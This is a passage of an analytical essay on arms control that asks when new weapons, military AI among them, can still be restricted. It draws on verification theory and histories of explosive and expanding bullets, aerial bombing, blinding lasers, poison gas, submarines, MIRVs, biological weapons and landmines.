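That gives the minimum amount of monitoring. There is also a maximum, beyond which the inspectors learn so much that their government would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to honour the deal. If the inspected state cannot safely allow more than a 50% chance of detection, a deal is possible for only the slower of the two technologies.

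Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. This is a serious objection to the simple usefulness view, because it implies that states could control even a decisive weapon if they could find a harmless way to check compliance.

Arms control between the world wars and weapons inspections in 1990s Iraq both support the argument. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies could easily count battleships, which took years to build in open yards, whereas limits on air and land forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996.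 The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

In the third case, the two sides solved the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either. Negotiators then designed narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

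Restrictions on military AI are hard to verify even before any army depends on the technology. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a smart missile can look exactly like a dumb one, and that a government could let inspectors examine its software and then change it after they left. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, software makes cheating quicker to carry out and harder to detect. A ban on the imagined targeting tool would have faced this problem as early as the first demonstration.

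Adoption can make a militarily useful technology even harder to restrict. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 weapons technologies in *Dual Use Deception* and argue that inspection becomes more dangerous for the inspected state as a technology spreads through its armed forces and civilian economy. States tolerate inspectors in nuclear plants because the plants reveal little about the rest of their forces. An inspector checking software that an army uses for targeting, supply and communications could learn about all three. Vaynman and Volpe expect this to obstruct limits on military AI even after its effects are well understood. They suggest regulating what states do with AI, which outsiders can sometimes observe, though other states could then respond only after the harm had occurred.

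Their cases include a window that closed and another that opened late. In the 1960s, when satellites did only a few jobs, the superpowers agreed to limit weapons in space. By the late 1970s satellites had many military and civilian uses, and almost any spacecraft might have hidden a weapon, so talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Negotiations on freezing long-range missiles failed in 1964, partly because military rockets were hard to tell from space launchers. Both sides had fielded the missiles in large numbers by the 1970s, but they reached agreements that decade, after the missiles had moved into underground silos that looked nothing like civilian launch sites.

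### Usefulness and dependence are hard to separate

Scharre and Lamberth concede part of the case for acting early. They accept that a new technology can be easier to ban because states don't yet depend on it for security and no officials in the armed forces have a stake in defending it. They also warn that governments may want to limit some uses of AI only after armies have adopted them, when it could be too late to put "the genie back into the bottle".

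Early on, governments also don't know how useful a weapon will be. Before the First World War, nobody knew how useful gas would be in battle. States were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons in 1899, but much less willing to give up bombing from the air after the invention of the aeroplane. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. Someone who thinks military usefulness decides can say that the restriction failed, as predicted, once the weapon improved. But the same history shows that states will sometimes agree to give up a capability before they know its value, and campaigners for early action are counting on this.

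Even in hindsight, scholars can disagree about how useful a weapon was. Watts thinks chemical weapons never offered enough advantage to count as effective, so their prohibition fits the theory. Crootof thinks they have proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception. Since these scholars largely share the theory but disagree about its most important case, they need a measure of usefulness that doesn't depend on whether states kept the weapon, because otherwise the theory can explain any outcome.

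Adoption also changes how useful a weapon is. In the earlier example of the targeting tool, a ban cost the army almost five times as much just after the purchase as before it, though the tool had not improved. An observer who arrived after the analysts had left would see an army that could barely fight without its software, and would be right to call the software indispensable. But much of that usefulness would have come from the army's decision to reorganise around the tool.

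Watts raises the opposite problem. States rarely deploy weapons that plainly violate the laws of war, so the weapons they haven't deployed include many that would have been easy to ban anyway. For instance, no army had fielded blinding lasers when states banned them, but armies could also still use lasers that only dazzle the enemy. A fair test would compare equally useful weapons that armies had adopted to different degrees, but few such pairs exist.

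Other causes may matter as much as either of these. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, according to New Books Network's summary *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between enemies. Such an opportunity could come at any stage of a weapon's adoption.

### Three uses of AI

These criteria give different predictions for different uses of AI, whereas a warning about a single closing window treats them alike.

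AI that recommends targets should be very hard to ban. Commanders value its speed, and it causes no distinctive injury because the attack uses ordinary shells. A human still approves each attack, so the public may find the tool less frightening than a robot that kills on its own. Scharre and Lamberth also note that many military uses of AI simply process images or data, and it isn't obvious where acceptable analysis ends and targeting begins. Watts's findings suggest that states might accept rules on how commanders use such tools, such as a minimum time for review. But an outsider could hardly check whether an officer had studied a recommendation or just clicked on it.

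On the usefulness view, the prospects for restricting autonomous attack depend on the weapon. Navies will probably keep autonomous systems that shoot down incoming missiles, because people react too slowly to replace them. A ban on weapons that hunt people has a better chance, because they are more notorious and an army may have other ways to do the same job. Such a ban would still be hard to verify, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, because inspectors can see size and weapons. That rule would be much easier to check, but armies would also have to give up the small armed drones that humans fly. On the usefulness view, they will refuse if those drones are winning battles.

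Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons looks easiest to restrict, though it is the most dangerous of the three. A leader who hands over that decision loses control of the country's most important weapons and saves perhaps a few minutes. Few states have nuclear weapons, and the rule is simple, since it only requires a human to decide. Several nuclear powers have already promised to follow it. But no adversary could see whether a state was keeping its promise, as Scharre and Lamberth say of any limit on AI in nuclear command. States may honour the rule mainly because they don't want the capability. That could change if a government began to fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order a launch.

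## The view that early rules pay off even when they fail

Some scholars of arms control recommend judging each early rule twice, first by whether it restrained the weapon and then, perhaps decades later, by whether it gave lawyers and diplomats something to build on. They think supporters of the previous two views, who judge a restriction by whether states accept and obey it, stop too soon.

If this view is right, missing the window does less damage than Garcia fears. Governments that can't get a binding ban on some military use of AI should then accept a weak or temporary rule, because a later generation may be able to strengthen it. But the view also suits diplomats, who can use it to describe almost any failure as groundwork. Most of the evidence for it comes from three early rules, on bullets, bombing and lasers.

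### Campaigning before there are victims

Neil Renic, who researches the ethics and law of new weapons, has sorted restrictions by their timing. *Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2020), the University of Oxford's notice for a seminar he gave, lists three points at which states can regulate a weapon: before anyone has used it in battle, while it is new and in limited use, or after armies have used it widely for a sustained period. Real cases blur these categories, and scholars usually count a rule as early even if a few units have already tried the weapon.

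Governments are hard to interest in early rules because the weapon has not yet hurt many people. Human Rights Watch's *Harnessing outrage to rein in the cruel weapons of war* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a new weapon causes a disaster and public anger then forces governments to limit it. Without a disaster, a government that wants the weapon can dismiss the harm as speculation. Scholars call this the urgency gap. When delegates at The Hague discussed gas shells in 1899, for instance, the American admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that nobody could prove a shell inhumane before anyone had developed it.

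Campaigners try to close the gap by constructing shock, which means getting people to feel about a future weapon as they already feel about an old one. They also try to tie the new weapon to an existing ban, a related tactic that the political scientist Richard Price called grafting. If the old ban covers weapons that cause needless suffering, campaigners only have to show that the new weapon does so too, without having to persuade governments of the principle again.

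Grafting is the main reason an early rule might pay off even after it fails. Each ban adds principles and precedents that later campaigners can use, so the next ban should be slightly easier to get. This resembles Arthur's increasing returns, except that the law becomes entrenched rather than the technology.

### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 a modified version would also explode inside a human body, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*. Russia offered to give up the bullet if other states did the same, possibly to stop its rivals from adopting it.

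The result was the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (1868), usually called the St Petersburg Declaration. Its 19 parties gave up explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use*, calls it the first modern law of war to regulate a weapon for being too destructive. The promise applied only to wars among the parties and lapsed if an outsider joined the fighting. Britain had pressed to limit the promise to signatories, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies.

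The drafters also wrote down two ideas that outlasted the bullet. The first was the general principle that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, so weapons that uselessly increase the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, are contrary to the laws of humanity. The second was a promise to reach a further understanding when science produced new weapons.

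By the 1890s armies had rifles that fired small, fast bullets and often left clean wounds. British officers complained that these bullets failed to stop a charging enemy, and the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making one that expanded on impact. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) describes its use on India's north-western frontier and in Sudan in 1898, and quotes surgeons on its effects. The entry wound looked ordinary, but a surgeon who put a finger inside often found a large, ragged cavity with broken bone sticking into it.

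Members of Parliament asked in 1898 whether the new bullet broke the St Petersburg Declaration. Ministers replied, correctly, that it expanded and did not explode, but this didn't answer the complaint that Britain was ignoring the spirit of a promise it had signed. At the Hague peace conference the next year, the British delegate Sir John Ardagh argued that soldiers needed the bullet in colonial wars, against men who kept charging after two or three hits. The president of the commission considering the ban replied that its wording resembled the language Britain had approved in 1868. The conference banned expanding bullets over British objections. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 because using the bullets was hurting its reputation, although some officers still wanted them.

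The ban on expanding bullets is the best evidence that early rules help later ones. Britain had already fielded the bullet and thought it valuable, so if adoption closes the window for restrictions, the ban should have been hard to get. But a promise made 31 years earlier about a different bullet helped opponents restrict it.

It is less clear how much the old promise contributed to the ban. Other governments liked the ban partly because they expected it to hurt Britain more than themselves. Chas finds similar calculations behind the conference itself. Russia, which had called it, was struggling to pay for artillery to match the new quick-firing guns of Germany and Austria-Hungary. Rivals who wanted to handicap Britain would probably have tried to do so without the St Petersburg Declaration, but it gave them a respectable argument that Britain found awkward to reject. Armies also lost fairly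 little by giving up the bullet in a European war, where ordinary bullets were effective enough, so the outcome also fits the view that a weapon's usefulness decides whether it is restricted.

The ban had narrower effects than its place in legal history suggests. Abbenhuis notes that expanding bullets became commonplace after 1899 among hunters and police forces, whom the rules of war did not cover. In both world wars, people used the name "dum-dum" to discredit those they accused of firing such bullets, and a German postcard from around 1916 denounced Germany's enemies for using them. These accusations show that some people cared about the rule, but they are weak evidence that armies obeyed it.

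The rule also did least for the people whose injuries had prompted it. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth (2022) emphasise in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* that racist thinking and imperial interests influenced those who wrote the laws of war in this period. Lena Trabucco writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that many colonial powers claimed the ban covered only wars between European nations. Trabucco argues that a rule on AI weapons therefore needs credible verification and has to apply in every kind of war. A loophole that seems a reasonable concession for an early agreement may leave the people most likely to face the weapon unprotected.

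### Bombing from the air

The same 1899 conference banned dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The ban, Hague *Declaration (IV,1)* (1899), is an example of grafting, since its drafters wrote that the sentiments of the St Petersburg Declaration had inspired them. Delegates limited the ban to five years because balloons of the time could not reliably hit a military target and they expected a better airship soon.

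The ban on discharging projectiles and explosives from balloons took effect in September 1900 and expired in September 1905, according to the Dutch government's official list of its parties, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. The United States and the Ottoman Empire signed but never ratified, and Britain is not on the list. The ban lapsed for two years until a second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, though several major powers stayed out. The British text in FCDO's *Declaration prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) specifies that the renewal would last until the close of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* still lists the ban as in force.

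Britain's behaviour complicates the idea that states protect useful weapons and give up useless ones. In 1899 the British field marshal Lord Wolseley wanted the army to explore dropping bombs from balloons, since better weapons could make up for smaller numbers, and Britain refused to join the ban. By 1907 the government had begun to worry that aircraft would threaten its lead at sea, so it supported renewing the ban. France, Germany and Italy, which had made more progress in the air, opposed renewal because they expected to gain from the weapon. Britain went on trying to restrict bombing at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934.

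A weapon's apparent usefulness can therefore lead some governments to support a ban and others to oppose it. Each government's position depends on who it expects to benefit, and it may guess wrong. Britain did not foresee how much aircraft would add to its naval defences. Early uncertainty can help campaigners, because a government may back a restriction it would reject if it understood the weapon better. Britain's effort still failed, and Watts found that powerful states usually fail when they try to suppress a weapon that threatens them.

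An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire in Libya. By the end of the First World War, all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Lawyers drafted rules in 1923 that would have prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted them. At the League's disarmament conference, the United States proposed abolishing bombers. Other governments rejected the plan, and some pointed out that a country could convert its airliners into bombers. States did not agree on binding rules for air attacks on targets on land until a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, 78 years after the balloon ban.

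People who think the early rules paid off point to traces they left in the meantime. France defended its first large-scale bombing of German factories, in 1915, by saying the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations invoked the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. In 1963 a court in Tokyo treated those rules as customary law, which is binding without a treaty, when it considered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

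But between 1911 and 1977, bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in Germany and Japan alone. The early rules were a partial success only if they saved lives in those years, or if the 1977 rules would otherwise have come later or been weaker. There isn't much evidence of either. The French excuse suggests that governments felt a need to justify themselves, but France carried out the raid anyway. At the start of the Second World War, several states pledged not to target civilians from the air, but the pledges soon collapsed. By 1977, diplomats could also cite the devastation of several countries, so they could probably have argued for limits without the 1923 text.

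A more practical explanation for the delay is that guided bombs may have done more than the early rules to make the later ones acceptable. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states at first held back from bombing cities, then abandoned those limits during war, when they proved hard to keep. Air forces in the 1940s often could not hit a factory without hitting the town around it. By the 1970s the richest air forces had guided bombs, so a duty to distinguish military targets from civilians restricted them less than it would have restricted their predecessors.

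The 1977 rules also differ in kind from the 1899 ban. In 1899 states agreed not to drop any explosives from the air for five years, while the 1977 rules limit what air forces may attack but let them keep their bombers. The chance of giving up the capability had largely gone by 1907, four years before anyone bombed from an aeroplane and long before any army had a bomber force. Integration cannot explain that, because there was almost nothing to integrate. Governments only had to expect that the weapon would be valuable. Yet the chance of regulating its use stayed open for another seventy years, through two world wars and complete adoption. A single window that closes when armies adopt a weapon therefore explains neither outcome.

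### Blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and by the 1980s engineers could also build lasers to destroy soldiers' eyesight. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that use illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives an insider's account of the response in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. A few states interested in the weapons opposed the resolution, and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden tried again at the United Nations and met the same indifference. A 1988 US legal memorandum, in the ICRC's online casebook, cited the failure of these proposals as evidence that other countries did not want a ban.

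The ICRC then collected evidence at four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, which covered the physics of lasers, their medical effects, the psychology of sudden blindness and the law. It needed this evidence because opponents argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. Many officials also doubted that the law should limit what one soldier could do to another during combat, though they readily accepted that it should protect civilians.

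In 1994 the ICRC condensed its findings into an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The brochure was designed to shock, and it seems to have worked. But campaigners could make an unused weapon frightening only because armies had already used an older one on a huge scale, with disastrous results. A technology without such a precedent would be harder to present in this way.

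Two new laser weapons also helped. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet promoting its ability to injure an enemy's eyes. An American rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away was due to go into production for the US Army the same year. Doswald-Beck writes that these discouraging developments had the useful effect of "eliminating a certain indifference" in government ministries.

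The United States was the only country to oppose a new treaty at the last preparatory meeting in January 1995. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, and at the end of July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations. The army was ordered to stop its laser programme on 5 October, and on 13 October the parties to the CCW adopted the ban as its fourth protocol.

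Self-interest played a part here too. The lasers would have cost about as much as a rifle, and experts at one ICRC meeting predicted that rich countries would have them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, this helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

The ban has limits that made it easier to accept. It covers the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It excludes incidental blindness from lasers used for other purposes, such as measuring distance. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, and the chairman agreed that the inspections would have to be intrusive. The negotiators avoided this problem, which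 Coe and Vaynman describe, by leaving production out.

The protocol came into force in July 1998. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed on the battlefield. By July 2024, 110 states had ratified it, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*.

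The claim that nobody had deployed the weapon needs some qualification. Doswald-Beck mentions in a footnote that British warships carried a blinding laser in the early 1980s. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier who was looking through a rangefinder in the same war, and that the ICRC considered him one of the first known victims. The ban therefore came just as a few forces were starting to field the weapon. Compared with the stages of adoption for the imaginary targeting tool, the American laser was close to getting its budget line, but no brigade had yet trained with it or rewritten a manual around it.

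In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Renic concludes from this that the best opportunity for a ban comes when governments expect a battle-ready version of the weapon very soon. Renic calls this period the viability window. Before it opens, governments treat the weapon as fantasy, and once armies are using it, some governments have something to lose from a ban. The window for lasers was short. Nine years of effort had produced no treaty, but states then agreed on one within about six months of the Norinco advertisement.

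In the laser case, restriction was hard at first for lack of interest, then briefly became easier, whereas the usual picture is that it is easiest at the very beginning and gets steadily harder. Campaigners who start too soon may therefore still accomplish something. The ICRC's meetings, draft wording and network of supporters were ready when attention arrived, and six months would hardly have been enough without them.

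### Whether the laser ban is a precedent

Human Rights Watch wrote *Precedent for Preemption* in 2015 to persuade CCW members to ban autonomous weapons as they had banned blinding lasers. It argued that the two weapons raised similar worries about humanity, harm to civilians, proliferation and gaps in the law. It also answered the fear that a ban would hold back useful technology by pointing out that since 1995 armies had kept improving laser guidance and surgeons had made laser eye surgery routine.

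Crootof replied that the laser ban succeeded for reasons that mostly don't apply to autonomous weapons. States understood what a blinding laser does, so they knew exactly what they were giving up. They could also still use dazzling lasers as a substitute, as American forces later did in Iraq. Autonomous weapons, she argued, are harder to define and sometimes have no substitute. She thought they were more like crossbows and submarines, for which bans had failed.

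Human Rights Watch had conceded part of this. It accepted that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons might, and concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons was even more urgent. Crootof objects, convincingly, that the more a weapon might change war, the more a ban could achieve, but the less willing states will be to accept one. The laser case shows that an early ban can hold when the weapon is narrow and replaceable, but it provides little evidence about weapons that are neither.

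Renic agrees that the analogy is imperfect, since nobody has suggested that autonomous weapons injure people differently from weapons under human control. Renic uses the laser case only for its lesson about timing, and even that may be of limited help. In 2015 Crootof already considered some autonomous weapons to be in service, so the viability window for those weapons had closed before most of the diplomacy began.

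Still, Crootof's own recommendation partly supports the case for early rules. She proposed a framework treaty on autonomous weapons, to which states could add protocols on particular problems as they reached agreement. The CCW has that structure. States adopted it in 1980 with three protocols, none of them about lasers, and in 1995 they were able to add a ban on blinding lasers without building a new institution. They had called the 1995 conference mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, but according to SIPRI they failed to finish that task there. Armies around the world already used landmines, while hardly any had blinding lasers. The contrast fits the argument for acting early but doesn't prove it, because landmines were also more useful.

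### Banning the wrong thing

An early rule can also restrict the wrong thing. In Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use*, a guest contributor complained that the laser protocol forbids weapons designed to blind people but permits lasers that burn them to death, provided the attack is otherwise lawful. The ICRC had argued that blindness was uniquely terrible because no treatment or device could restore sight. An earlier Just Security post objected that medicine was already making progress against blindness, and that a ban on a particular technology may rest on facts that science later overturns. Even if that objection is right, the ban has probably done little harm, since armies gave up a weapon they could do without. A similar mistake about a system that protects a ship's crew would be more serious.

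A rule can also be too narrow. The 1868 St Petersburg Declaration prohibited exploding bullets, and engineers produced similar wounds with expanding ones. Defenders of early rules reply that the law adapted, and in this case it did. They expect a rule to last until governments are ready to strengthen it, but a mistake in the rule can last too. Pierson argues that political institutions become hard to change once people have organised around them, and this applies to treaties as much as to weapons programmes. A poor definition of an autonomous weapon could last for decades, especially in a forum where one country can block a correction. Governments may also sign a weak agreement to escape pressure for a strong one.

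Some advocates try to avoid the problem by regulating human control over weapons, whatever technology the weapons use. Such a rule should age better than a ban on a specific device, but it lacks the clear line that helped the laser ban. The St Petersburg drafters combined a ban precise enough for any quartermaster to apply with a general principle that later negotiators could extend. The ban covered only one kind of bullet, and most of the declaration's later influence came from the principle.

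None of this establishes how often early rules pay off, because scholars chose the three cases from a small group and already knew that each had left a mark on later law. An early rule that nobody cited again would be the best evidence against the view, but it would also be the easiest to overlook. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2017) assembled data on anticipatory agreements since 1850 and examined two lesser-known cases, weather weapons and launch systems on the deep seabed.

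The successes also came slowly, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to repeat them with AI. It took 31 years to extend the ban on explosive bullets to expanding ones, and another eight for Britain to accept the extension. Bullets change little in that time, but a developer can use a software update to change what a targeting tool does.

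## Weapons restricted after they were fielded

Britain had already issued expanding bullets to its soldiers when it agreed to give them up, so fielding a weapon doesn't always end the chance of restricting it. But bullets are easy to replace, and five histories of more important weapons are a harder test of whether restriction is still possible after fielding.

| Weapon | First use in war | Wide fielding | Main restrictions |
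|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 1914 | 1915–18 | 1925 ban on use, 1993 ban on possession |
| Submarines | American Civil War | First World War | No ban; rules of 1936 collapsed |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 2024, by Russia in Ukraine, without nuclear warheads | From 1970 | 1993 ban never took effect |
| Biological weapons | Around 1940, by Japan | Stockpiles only | American renunciation in 1969, ban in 1972 |
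| Landmines and cluster munitions | American Civil War (mines), Second World War (cluster munitions) | Second World War onwards | Weak rules in 1980, bans in 1997 and 2008 |

### Poison gas

The 1899 Hague conference that banned expanding bullets also adopted a declaration against gas, but it covered only gas delivered by projectiles. In August 1914 the French army tried tear gas grenades, which French police had already used. The gas dispersed in the open air and had no effect. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Germany still hurried to develop gas because it feared missing out on a valuable weapon. It fired 3,000 irritant shells at British troops that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in January 1915, again without effect.

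On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured 6,000 French troops. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the 1899 Hague declaration mentioned only projectiles. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas from artillery and no longer claimed to comply with the declaration.

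Armies fired 66 million gas shells during the First World War. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, so there were more than 700 shells for each death. Troops with masks usually survived, and gas made the war more miserable but had little effect on its outcome.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, even though every major army had just used gas in the First World War. States could still make and store these weapons, and many reserved the right to reply in kind. By then, adoption had given some people an interest in keeping gas. General Amos Fries, head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, called it just as sportsmanlike as the machine gun. His service and the chemical industry lobbied against the protocol, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. This supports the view that a weapon acquires defenders once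 it is adopted, but the defenders of gas delayed one important country by fifty years without stopping the others from ratifying.

In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and almost never used gas in battle. Japan used small amounts against China, which had none. Scharre and Lamberth think countries held back mainly because generals now knew gas would bring retaliation without changing the outcome. British planners expected ordinary bombs to work better against a German landing on the beaches, and kept gas for attacks on captured ports. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "no gas" was also a rule simple enough for enemies to settle on without talking to each other, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

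The Geneva Protocol failed in the 1980s, when Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians who could not retaliate with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned production and possession in 1993 and required states to destroy their stockpiles. By then the Cold War was over, and the superpowers had little use for theirs.

A full ban on chemical weapons came 78 years after the gas attack at Ypres, but wide fielding had not made it impossible. Although every major arsenal held gas, no army had reorganised itself around it, and a gunner who ran out of gas shells could fire high explosive from the same gun.

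### Submarines

In 1899 Russia also proposed banning the submarine, which had played a minor part in the American Civil War. Most delegates expected its short range to confine it to coastal defence, where it would help countries that could not afford a large navy. They voted the ban down. A Belgian delegate recalled in 1907 that most powers had seemed willing to accept a ban if everybody did, but he no longer saw any interest in the idea. If adoption is what closes the window for restrictions, 1899 should have been an excellent time for a ban, since no navy yet relied on submarines.

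By 1915 Germany relied on submarines, which were its best means of attacking British trade in response to Britain's blockade. The United States proposed that submarines follow the old rules on warning merchant ships and protecting their crews. Germany agreed, but Britain refused.

Britain had made the rules harder to follow. It had begun arming merchant ships in 1913. It assured the Americans that these ships would never fire first, but told their captains to fire on any submarine that was obviously pursuing them with hostile intent. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* and killed more than 1,000 passengers. Germany limited its submarine attacks at times after American protests, then dropped the limits in January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate. The United States entered the war that April.

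Britain proposed a ban on submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. France and others replied that the problem was how navies had used submarines, not the submarines themselves. The conference did limit battleships, the ships that navies valued most. Britain and the United States accepted equal tonnage, Japan three-fifths as much, and France and Italy about a third each. These limits and their successors lasted 14 years, until Japan let them expire. Countries can therefore accept limits on the number of a central weapon even when they won't accept a ban, because a navy can have fewer battleships without changing how it fights.

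In 1936 governments reaffirmed that submarines had to follow the old rules. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to obey them, but he began making exceptions within weeks. Radio had made compliance even harder, because an unarmed merchant ship could now report a submarine's position to British warships. In December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, the same practice that had led the United States to war with Germany in 1917.

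This history supports the usefulness view. Governments rejected a ban when submarines were a curiosity and again when they were a proven weapon. The rules they did adopt required crews to give up stealth, the submarine's only real advantage.

### Missiles with several warheads

The best example of a short window that closed is the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States developed MIRVs in the 1960s, largely to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union seemed to be building. It began flight tests on 16 August 1968, when President Lyndon Johnson was about to announce arms talks with Moscow. He called off the announcement after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia a few days later.

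The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, and by June 1970 the US Air Force was putting the new missiles into silos. Deployment began 22 months after the first test, and the two governments negotiated for only about seven of those months.

Testing probably mattered more than deployment. Each side could watch the other's missiles release their warheads during a test, but satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile in its silo. In 1969, senators who wanted to stop MIRVs therefore called for a halt to testing while a ban would still have been fairly easy to check. Richard Nixon's administration considered a moratorium but kept testing.

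In April 1970 each government proposed a ban that favored its own side. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, which would have frozen its lead, and demanded the kind of on-site inspections Moscow had rejected for years. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let its engineers catch up while leaving the United States unable to verify the ban. The negotiators soon dropped the subject.

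SALT I, signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers for land-based missiles and let each side add submarine launchers only to replace older ones. It did not limit warheads, so both sides could keep adding them to their existing missiles. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by the mid-1970s. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, told reporters he wished he had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more carefully in 1969 and 1970. In his view, then, the time to act had been around the tests and first deployments, well before SALT I.

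The argument that MIRVs were always too useful to restrict is reasonable for 1970 but less convincing for the months before August 1968. MIRVs multiplied a country's warheads cheaply, and the American demand for inspections suggests that the US government didn't much want a deal. But before August 1968 neither side had tested the weapon, so a test ban would have restricted both about equally, and each could have monitored the other's compliance. Once the Americans had tested MIRVs, any ban had to favour one side.

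If that is right, the window for restriction started to close when one rival pulled ahead, nearly two years before fielding and before any change in doctrine. Anyone watching for signs of dependence would have reacted too late. This may be a bigger problem for military AI, because satellites cannot observe a company testing targeting software on recorded video.

The two countries tried again to restrict MIRVs after the Cold War. START II, signed in January 1993, would have banned them on land-based missiles, partly because a silo holding many warheads is a tempting target for a first strike. The treaty never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States still reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, finishing in 2014, but kept several on its submarine missiles. Part of the capability could therefore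 still be removed 44 years after deployment, but by then the arms race that an early ban might have prevented had already happened.

### Biological weapons

Nixon had much more success with biological weapons. The United States had worked on them since the Second World War, and by 1969 it had laboratories, a production plant in Arkansas and a stockpile. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced the use of biological weapons, limited research to defence and ordered the disposal of the stockpile. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970.

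The American biological weapons programme had run for more than 25 years, but the budgets and careers attached to it were not enough to lock it in. No commander was counting on it to win a battle, because germs take days to disable anyone and the weather can carry them the wrong way. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Officials worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so the richest military power had good reason to discourage everyone from having one. The government turned over part of the programme's main laboratory, Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research.

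Nixon could also renounce biological weapons without Soviet consent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The American renunciation survived because it did not depend on Soviet compliance. A government can unilaterally renounce any capability it would be better off without, but probably not one it expects to need against a rival that cheats.

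### Landmines and cluster munitions

Armies had used landmines for more than a century before most of the world banned the anti-personnel kind, which a person sets off by stepping on it or coming near. The CCW's 1980 rules allowed mines near towns only if the mines were close to a military target or armies had marked the minefield. The rules allowed air-dropped mines only if armies recorded where the mines fell or the mines deactivated themselves. Many armies ignored these rules, and some laid mines to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s, according to Scharre and Lamberth, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries.

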